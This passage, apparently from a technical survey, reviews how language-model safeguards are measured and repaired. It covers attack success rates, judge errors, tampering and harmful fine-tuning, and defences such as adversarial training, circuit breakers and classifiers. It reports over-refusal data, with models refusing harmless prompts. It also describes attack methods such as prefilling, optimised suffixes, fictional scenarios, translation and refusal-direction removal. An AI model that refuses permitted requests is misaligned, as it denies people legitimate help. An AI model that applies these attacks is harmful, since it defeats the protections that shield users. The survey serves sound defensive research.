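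Let $q$ be a harmful request, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of permitted changes, and $H(q,a;\theta)$ the harm, from 0 to 1, in the model's response to $q$ after change $a$. The measure of violation is then

$$R(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(q,a;\theta)\big]$$

Suppose three attacks succeed on 2%, 5% and 80% of harmful requests. The mean is 29%, but the worst case is 80%, and an attacker will use the most effective attack. A repair that blocks the two weak attacks leaves the worst case at 80%. The mean also depends on which attacks the testers include. If they add seven that always fail, the mean drops to 8.7%, although the model is no safer.

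The formula assumes the attacker uses one attack for all requests, but a real attacker can switch between attacks. If the three attacks succeed on entirely different requests, trying all three works on 87% of requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. No single jailbreak had an average harm score above 0.74 on any model, but choosing the best one for each request gave averages of 0.95 to 0.99.

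### Changes to the prompt, the activations and the weights

A claim that a model is robust means little without a definition of $\mathcal{A}$. Anyone who can use a model can change the prompt, for instance by translating a request, setting it in a fictional story or adding an optimised string of characters. Changing the activations, as steering does, requires access to the weights. Changing the weights usually means fine-tuning, which an attacker can do with downloaded weights or through a company's fine-tuning service.

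A model can withstand one kind of attack and fail under another. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering, which change activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about this knowledge for the original model and three of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%. The last column is a conversation score from 0 to 1.

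| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting was almost completely successful against prompt attacks, but tampering brought back nearly all the suppressed knowledge. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood tampering much better, but the resulting model's text was often not fluent.

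These figures concern knowledge, not refusals, but Che and colleagues also found that tampering worked on all the safety-tuned models they tested. Robustness to changes in activations doesn't imply robustness to changes in weights either. Using *TamperBench*, a benchmark of tampering attacks, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning damaged models with 7 to 8 billion parameters much more than an attack on activations did.

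Even robustness to prompts depends on the type of jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight types on Llama 2 7B with 50 harmful requests. According to an AI judge, three types never succeeded, while a fictional scenario succeeded on 30% of the requests. The mean success rate across the eight types was 10%.

### Accidental and deliberate loss of safety

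Fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour even when nobody intends it. In what Hossain and colleagues call accidental tampering, a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and it begins to comply with requests it used to refuse. In malicious tampering, that is the goal. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write an attacker's fine-tuning data as a mixture of benign and harmful examples:

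$$D = (1-p)\,D_{\text{benign}} + p\,D_{\text{harmful}}$$

In accidental loss, $p$ is typically 0. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can set $p$ to 1, while one who uses a company's fine-tuning service may keep it small. The company may then notice nothing, because the model still does its stated task well.

Accidental and deliberate loss need different measures. The average loss over typical datasets is a fair measure of accidental risk, because ordinary developers don't search for the dataset that does the most damage. Deliberate attackers do, so testers must also search for the worst case. Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials with different settings for each pair of model and attack and keep the most harmful result that meets their conditions. They also report the average over malicious attacks, which roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would need.

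Resisting damage is also different from being repairable afterwards. Suppose fine-tuning raises model A's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 20%, and no repair gets it below 15%. Model B's rate rises from 5% to 70%, but a repair brings it back to 6%. A company that hosts its customers' models might prefer B if it tests and repairs each model before anyone uses it. If the weights are downloadable, only resistance helps against a deliberate attack, because the attacker won't apply the repair. Repair also requires knowing what went wrong, and Akram and colleagues point out that a provider may not know which examples did the damage, or whether the customer will fine-tune the model again.

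### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies under a given attack. For $n$ requests and up to $K$ attempts at each, Nguyen and colleagues define it, in slightly simplified form, as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\big]$$

where $y_{it}$ is the model's $t$-th response to request $q_i$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge counts that response as a success. A published rate is hard to interpret without both $K$ and $J$.

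If each of $K$ attempts has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, this chance is 1% for one attempt and 60% for 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also sent their 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, their AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found at least one for about 42%.

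The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. On another model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially beat the fictional scenario by 64% to 32%, but lost by 16% to 66% when both were limited to five responses per request. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

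### Phrase matching and StrongREJECT

The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any response without one as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0% across three models, while an AI judge gave 2.7%. They reviewed 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

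Searching for harmful words has the opposite weakness. Akram and colleagues describe a refusal that scores 30 out of 100 on their keyword measure because it contains "harm", "illegal" and "address". A dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0. In two of their three models, this harm score fell after an attack that cut refusals from 100% to 50% or less.

StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues introduced, instead grades how useful a response would be to the attacker. It has 313 forbidden requests, and a language model rates each response. Let $r$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ and $c$ be ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is. Then

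$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 to a refusal, and also to a response that complies but is completely vague and unconvincing. A response that complies and has ratings of 4 and 3 for specificity and convincingness scores 0.625. On 1,361 responses with human ratings, phrase matching overestimated harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01.

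Phrase matching exaggerates how often jailbreaks succeed, partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues applied their 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that worse answers couldn't be due to refusals. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions.

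### Errors by AI judges

AI judges account for context better than a list of phrases does, but jailbreaks can produce text unlike anything the judges' developers tested them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses from four models under five attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing.

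That result overstates how badly they do in ordinary use. The set contained only responses that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had flagged as harmful, so most obvious refusals were missing. The human labellers also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the information was wrong, whereas StrongREJECT gives a low score to an unconvincing answer. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives the percentages the other way round, so it is unclear how many of the flagged responses were false alarms.

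Even rare false alarms matter when an attack generates many responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack based on mass sampling appeared strongest but was the weakest after a correction for false alarms.

Judges can also miss harm. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned classifier labeled none of the 150 attempts with the fictional scenario as successful, while the AI judge labeled 56 as successful. Without human labels for those responses, nobody can tell how many successes the classifier missed and how many responses the AI judge flagged wrongly.

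### Fewer refusals, safer content

A model can refuse less often than another and still produce less harmful text. If refusals are harmless, average harm is the share of requests the model answers multiplied by the average harm of those answers. A model that refuses half of all requests but answers the rest expertly can therefore be more dangerous than one that rarely refuses and gives useless answers.

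Akram and colleagues found a possible case of this when they hardened three versions of Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned them on harmful data. One version still refused 50% of requests, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave its responses an average harm score of 0.401. Another refused only 20%, but its responses averaged 0.315. If refusals scored zero, the remaining responses would average 0.80 for the first version and 0.39 for the second. However, there were only ten prompts, so the first version refused five and the second refused two. A second run of the latter produced four refusals.

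*Fool's Gold* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models internally encode harmfulness separately from refusal. An attack could therefore remove refusals without determining how harmful the resulting answers are.

### Over-refusal and loss of capability

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that measure alone can't detect over-refusal. To detect it, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful counterparts. For example, a harmless prompt might be about killing a Python process, which means stopping a program, and its counterpart about killing a person. The researchers sorted responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes refusing first and then answering.

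In 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and partially refused another 22%. It treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for drugs. Mistral 7B refused almost none of the harmless prompts but also complied with very dangerous requests. XSTest's harmful prompts are plain questions without jailbreaks, so refusing them all is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

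Attackers have to preserve useful behaviour too. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals but leaves it unable to reason is of little use to them, so Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if it lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. This limit serves the same purpose as the tolerance in the repair problem. When attacks were compared without it, the one that looked most harmful on Qwen3 8B had cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%. The limit makes sense for requests that require expertise, but someone who only wants to mass-produce insults could accept a much larger loss.

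### Why a finite test gives only a lower bound

A tester can try only some subset $S$ of the permitted changes, and

$$\max_{a \in S} \mathbb{E}_q[H] \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_q[H]$$

The worst result in a test is a lower bound on the true worst case, because no test can cover every possible input. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ strings of just 20 tokens. Even repeated tests of a single prompt can miss a failure. A model that complies with a prompt 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of refusing it 100 times in a row.

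The bound is least informative after a repair, because training against the tested attacks lowers the measured maximum whether or not the true maximum falls. *INSEP* (2026) makes this criticism of some defences against attacks that remove a model's "refusal direction", a direction in the activations that largely controls whether the model refuses. These defences train the model to keep refusing when one estimate of that direction is removed, but an attacker may use a different estimate. A fair test of a repair needs attacks that the developer didn't use to make it.

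Che and colleagues suggest testing models under harsher conditions than they will face in use. On 64 of their 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, it also recovered at least as much as attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful indication of what prompts might recover, but the exceptions show that it doesn't set an upper bound. The evidence is also limited to models derived from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

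A formal guarantee would need a proven upper limit on harm for every change in $\mathcal{A}$, including untried ones. FORGE's certificates don't provide this because they cover only the prompts in the repair set. For image classifiers, researchers can define $\mathcal{A}$ as all small changes to the pixels and sometimes prove that none of them alters the predicted label. Jailbreaks have no such natural boundary, since translating a request can change every word. Harm would also need an exact definition. If an AI judge supplied it, the guarantee would cover only what that judge labels as harmful.

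The guarantee would also have to account for repeated attempts. To keep the chance of any harmful response below 1% over a million independent attempts, the chance per attempt must be below about one in 100 million.

No guarantee against changes to the weights is possible without a limit on the attacker's resources, because someone with enough data and computing power can replace every weight in the model. A developer could at most prove the minimum resources an attacker would need to restore the harmful behaviour, such as the number of training examples or the amount of computation.

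## Making a model harder to jailbreak

The most direct repair for a jailbreak is adversarial fine-tuning, in which developers attack their own model, collect the prompts that succeed and train the model to refuse them. This works well against attacks that resemble the collected ones, but a good repair also has to cover attacks that its developers haven't seen. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks on six models. Prompts that give the model a fictional persona worked on at most 1% of harmful requests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while asking plainly worked on 7% and 5%. Luo and Han think the likely reason is safety training against well-known personas. But the best attack that disguises the request worked on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for plain requests given the same 36 attempts.

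### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training replaces the fixed list of prompts with an attacker that keeps searching as the model changes. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y$ a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. The attacker may make any change $\delta$ in a set $\Delta$. In the form that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use, the repaired weights $\theta$ minimise

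$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

The maximum represents the attacker's search for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely relative to the refusal. Training then adjusts the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely under that change. The last term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, to keep predictions on ordinary prompts $x'$ close to those of the original model $\theta_0$.

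Searching for $\delta$ takes a lot of computation when the attacker has to choose actual tokens. R2D2, an early method, trains against GCG, an attack that optimises a string of characters to append to the request. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that R2D2 needs 6,558 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training. R2D2 also generalised poorly to other attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG succeeded on only 7.8% of requests to a Mistral 7B model trained with R2D2, but two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded on 60% and 69%.

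Continuous adversarial training (CAT) takes much less computation because it adds $\delta$ to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. These vectors can change by any small amount, so gradient descent finds a damaging $\delta$ quickly. MixAT combines such changes with attacks that use real tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that training against appended strings of one length can protect a model against much longer ones. This evidence doesn't show that the protection extends to other types of attack.

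### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attacker inside the model. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers up to some point and $g_\theta$ the rest, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that is low when the model is likely to write a given text. In Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version, the attacker first finds

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

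and training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,r\big)$$

The attacker steers the activations towards the harmful answer $y$, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The limit $\epsilon$ stops the attacker from overwriting the activations. In the older, untargeted version, the attacker tries to make the refusal unlikely without aiming at a particular harmful answer. This version worked about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

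The theory behind LAT is that activations represent a prompt more abstractly than its tokens do, so one perturbation may stand in for many different jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four layers at once, only at the prompt's tokens, and also perturbed the token vectors. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

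| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |

LAT needed nine times as much computation as refusal training, but a tiny fraction of what R2D2 needed. It lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand, although they found it relatively difficult.

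### Circuit breakers

Refusal training and its adversarial variants train a model to refuse when it detects a harmful request. Circuit breakers instead target the internal states that occur while the model generates a harmful answer, whichever prompt led to it. In Che and colleagues' tests, this method, called representation rerouting, resisted prompt attacks but not tampering.

Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activations at selected layers and $h(x)$ those of the model in training. With harmful texts $x_s$ and harmless texts $x_r$, Zou and colleagues minimise

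$$c_s\max\big(0,\,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\|$$

The first term turns the states for harmful text away from their original direction. If the original state is $(1,0)$ and the new one $(0.6,0.8)$, the cosine is 0.6, and it reaches zero at $(0,1)$, a right angle. Turning the state further earns nothing, because of the maximum. The second term keeps the states for harmless text where they were. After $t$ of $T$ training steps, the weights are

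$$c_s=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

so training starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both terms. The later layers can't make use of the rerouted states, and the model breaks off into a refusal or incoherent text.

The training data must include harmful answers but don't need to include jailbreaks. A model that refuses reliably would seldom enter the harmful states during training, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some examples and left only the answers. For Llama 3 8B, the average success rate across nine attacks and plain harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and the model's score on a conversation benchmark barely changed.

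### How the repairs have held up

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested a range of published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Hu and colleagues compared several repairs of Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. The table gives percentages. The fourth column shows the share of requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded, and the last shows the rate of compliance on XSTest, where higher means less over-refusal.

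| Repair | Optimised string | Natural-sounding prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| LAT | 9 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 92 | 94 | 67 |
| CAT | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| MixAT | 4 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

All the repairs still worked against the optimised strings, but the older ones failed against fluent prompts that no one had optimised for a particular model. Some of the difference from the 2024 results comes from a harder test, since Hu and colleagues sampled several responses for each attack, which also raises the chance of a false positive from the automatic judge. But DAT did far better under the same conditions.

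Hu and colleagues argue that earlier training searched thoroughly around each prompt in a small dataset but left most of natural language uncovered. Their method, DAT, therefore generates new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer, and applies CAT to them. In a separate experiment, using 16 generated prompts per harmful behaviour instead of one cut the success rate of the natural-sounding attack from 54% to 22%.

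However, the natural-sounding prompts in the test were generated with the same technique as DAT's training prompts. On the other four attacks, DAT did about as well as CAT. This is good evidence that wider coverage protects against the type of prompt it covers, including for requests that weren't in the training data, but it doesn't show that DAT would withstand a new type.

### Editing unsafe answers

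Knowledge editing can repair a model using a single example. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeEdit, a benchmark for this kind of repair that combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts. It tests an edited model on the prompt used for the edit and on prompts with a new question, a new attack or both.

Their method, DINM, needs one attack prompt $x$ with a safe and an unsafe answer. An unsafe answer has no single subject whose key an editor could look up, as ROME does for a fact. DINM therefore picks the layer at which the model's states for the two answers differ most:

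$$\ell^*=\arg\max_\ell\big\|h_\ell^{\text{safe}}-h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\big\|$$

It then trains only the second MLP matrix of that layer for a few steps, minimising

$$-c\,\log p_\theta(r\mid x,S)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,S)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid q,S)\big)$$

The first term makes the safe answer $r$ more likely, and $c$ sets its weight. The second term preserves the model's response to an ordinary question $q$. $S$ is a short instruction that DINM adds to every prompt. This instruction helps the model refuse unsafe requests, so part of the improvement may come from the instruction rather than the edit.

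On prompts where both the question and the attack were new, the share of safe responses from Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 21% to 78%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 98% on the edited prompt but only 39% on these new ones. In Mistral 7B, the average share of safe responses across the four kinds of new prompt rose from 47% to 97%, while accuracy on trivia questions fell from 51% to 48%.

Many of the responses counted as safe after DINM edits may have been repetitive text rather than refusals. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied DINM to six models. Three of them, including Mistral 7B, then produced almost nothing but repetition, such as the word "Car" over and over. Safety classifiers don't flag such text, just as a model that writes gibberish can get a low bias score. Gentler edits caused less repetition but left more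 unsafe answers. Only Qwen2 7B became safer without noticeable damage.

Edits interfered with one another even with settings tuned to each model. When Dong and colleagues edited ten unsafe cases in sequence, failures fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2 7B got worse after more than eight edits. For most models, edits made in English also gave little protection in other languages. This is a serious gap because an attacker can translate a request.

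### Is safety training only a few tokens deep?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that one reason so many attacks work is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001, but the rest of the answer still has a probability of 0.9 once that token is in place. The model then produces the complete answer with a probability of 0.0009, but if an attacker supplies the first token, the probability rises to 0.9.

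Their evidence begins with refusals, which are very uniform. Llama 2 7B Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. The version without safety training gave harmful responses 69% of the time, but only 2% to 16% when they started its answer with one of five refusal phrases. They then measured, at each position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$, how far safety training had moved the model's predictions:

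$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Normal training data do little to change how a model responds after those first tokens, because people rarely write an answer that begins with harmful instructions and then turns into a refusal.

The suggested repair is to supply exactly such examples. Let $h_{\le k}$ be the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to minimise

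$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

with $\alpha=0.2$. The first term teaches the model to refuse even after $k$ harmful tokens, where $k$ is 0 half the time and otherwise between 1 and 100. The second trains it on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$. With just 256 harmful examples, the success of prefilling 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG's success on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Shallow training therefore seems to explain prefilling well but GCG only in part.

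*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adds support from a different method, which changes the order of the training examples. This method suppressed tokens between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models also resisted prefilling better.

Other findings complicate the claim. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The activations at the marker distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone. The models could evidently still recognise harm late in an answer, even when their output no longer reflected it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to a model's general tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and argues that this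 creates weaknesses beyond the opening tokens.

Depth may also be the wrong goal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request in writing before deciding whether to answer. The effect of the training is then concentrated around that decision, which comes early in the response but after the first words, and fades afterwards.

A repair can also be superficial in other ways. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning one such model raised the share of harmless responses to at least 99% under three attacks. When the researchers forced the model to process the prompts with the experts it had used before fine-tuning, the share fell to between 54% and 61%, because much of the repair consisted of avoiding the faulty experts.

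The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence for shallow safety training applies to selected models and settings, but doesn't establish that safety as a whole is just a filter added on top. This conclusion seems right, since most of the experiments use small open models.

### The opposite error: over-refusal

A model that becomes harder to jailbreak often becomes less useful. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, every form of adversarial training cut Llama 3 8B's compliance on XSTest from 66% to around 45%. Circuit breakers appear to avoid this drop, but Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their training data. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, circuit breakers raised the same model's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%.

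A developer might therefore want to repair over-refusal afterwards. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tested five steering methods for this on four models. The most careful one finds a direction $u$ for mistaken refusals and a direction $w$, of length 1, for justified ones. It then removes the overlap,

$$v=u-(u\cdot w)\,w$$

and projects $v$ out of the activations, so that justified refusals should remain.

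In ordinary tests, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with a difficult set of harmless requests from 43% to nearly 100%. Without steering, 97% of the model's responses to plain harmful requests were safe. Four of the five steering methods changed that figure by at most 4 percentage points, and the fifth lowered it by 10.

The researchers then put 25 known jailbreaks in front of the harmful requests. The unsteered model responded safely 55% of the time, and steering lowered this by 19 to 30 points. The most careful method lowered it by 25 points. The other three models lost 5 to 18 points. A plot of one model's activations suggests this happens because a jailbreak moves a harmful request close to the harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects the disguised request. A model repaired for over-refusal therefore needs to be tested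 against jailbreaks again, even if it still refuses every plain harmful request.

### Adding a classifier instead

Instead of repairing the model, developers can have a second system check its conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training examples using a written list of forbidden and permitted content.

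In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that evaded this system because neither classifier checked the whole exchange. They replaced the prompt classifier with one that evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system, and found 2 in 226,000 on the new one. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

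To save computation, a cheap classifier can screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final system, the cheap classifier is a linear probe on the model's own activations. With $\psi_t$ for the activations at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ for learned weights, training uses the average score over the last $M$ tokens,

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(w\cdot\psi_{t-k}+b\big)$$

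so that a single odd token doesn't make a harmless answer look dangerous.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, compared with the 0.38% reported for the first version. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. But expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find such universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The flag rate covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it can't be compared with refusal rates on XSTest.

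Zou and colleagues compared probes and circuit breakers more directly by training both on the same data, and the two defences refused harmless conversations at about the same rate. For Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 32.6% without a defence, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers didn't try to evade the probe, so this test may overstate how well it works.

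A company that runs its own models can use classifiers to give different users different protection without changing the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. With the earlier Fable 5, a flagged request could go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, but judges the filters to be quite sensitive. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5's classifiers have a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models and can block harmless prompts when the purpose is unclear. Classifiers can therefore cause over-refusal too, though adjusting a threshold is easier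 than retraining a model.

Developers can combine defences. Luo and Han compared 15 defences that screen or modify prompts or screen outputs. None was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety while only slightly reducing the quality of ordinary answers. Repair matters more for downloadable models, because anyone who runs the weights can leave the classifier out. Fine-tuning can remove a repair, but that takes more work.

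## Keeping and restoring safety when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two safety-tuned chat models for one pass over datasets that developers often use to make models more helpful. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the responses. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the worst rating.

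| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Explicitly harmful data did far more damage. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of response to 91.8% of the instructions. Adding 100 refusals to the training data cut this to 23.0%. When the model was trained on the Alpaca dataset instead, adding 1,000 refusals cut the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Neither fine-tuned model became as safe as it was before fine-tuning. Careless training settings can add to the damage, since Llama 2 generally lost more of its safety behaviour with a higher learning rate or smaller batches.

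### Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Later, *Vaccine* (2024) attributed the decline in safety to embedding drift, a change in the activations the model computes for the refusal examples from its safety training. In one experiment, this drift and the model's loss on those examples began to rise at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps. The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because some other change could have caused both.

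A model can also become better at producing harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, report that training on some harmful answers also lowered a model's loss on unseen ones. Training on SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, did not have this effect and hardly changed how harmful the model was. This explanation therefore fits deliberate attacks better than the accidental damage from Alpaca.

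Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, measured how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. For each layer, they divided the distance between the two groups' average activations by the typical spread within a group:

$$S_l=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{harmless}}-\mu_{\text{harmful}}\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mu_{\text{own group}}\|}$$

In Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuning lowered this ratio in most layers, and more so when the data contained more harmful examples. The explanations may describe the same change, since drifting activations could make the two kinds of request harder to distinguish.

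### Before, during or after fine-tuning

Developers can harden a model before anyone fine-tunes it by changing the original safety training so that later training does less damage. Only someone who controls the weights before release can do this, but every copy of the weights then has the protection. Defences during fine-tuning change the data or the training procedure. Qi and colleagues added refusals to the data, while Lisa, a 2024 method, alternates between training on the user's data and on safety examples. Other methods repair the model after fine-tuning.

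Hossain and colleagues point out that a developer can enforce the last two kinds only if it controls the fine-tuning. A company has that control when it trains models on data its customers upload and hosts the resulting models itself. People who download a model can still choose to repair accidental damage themselves.

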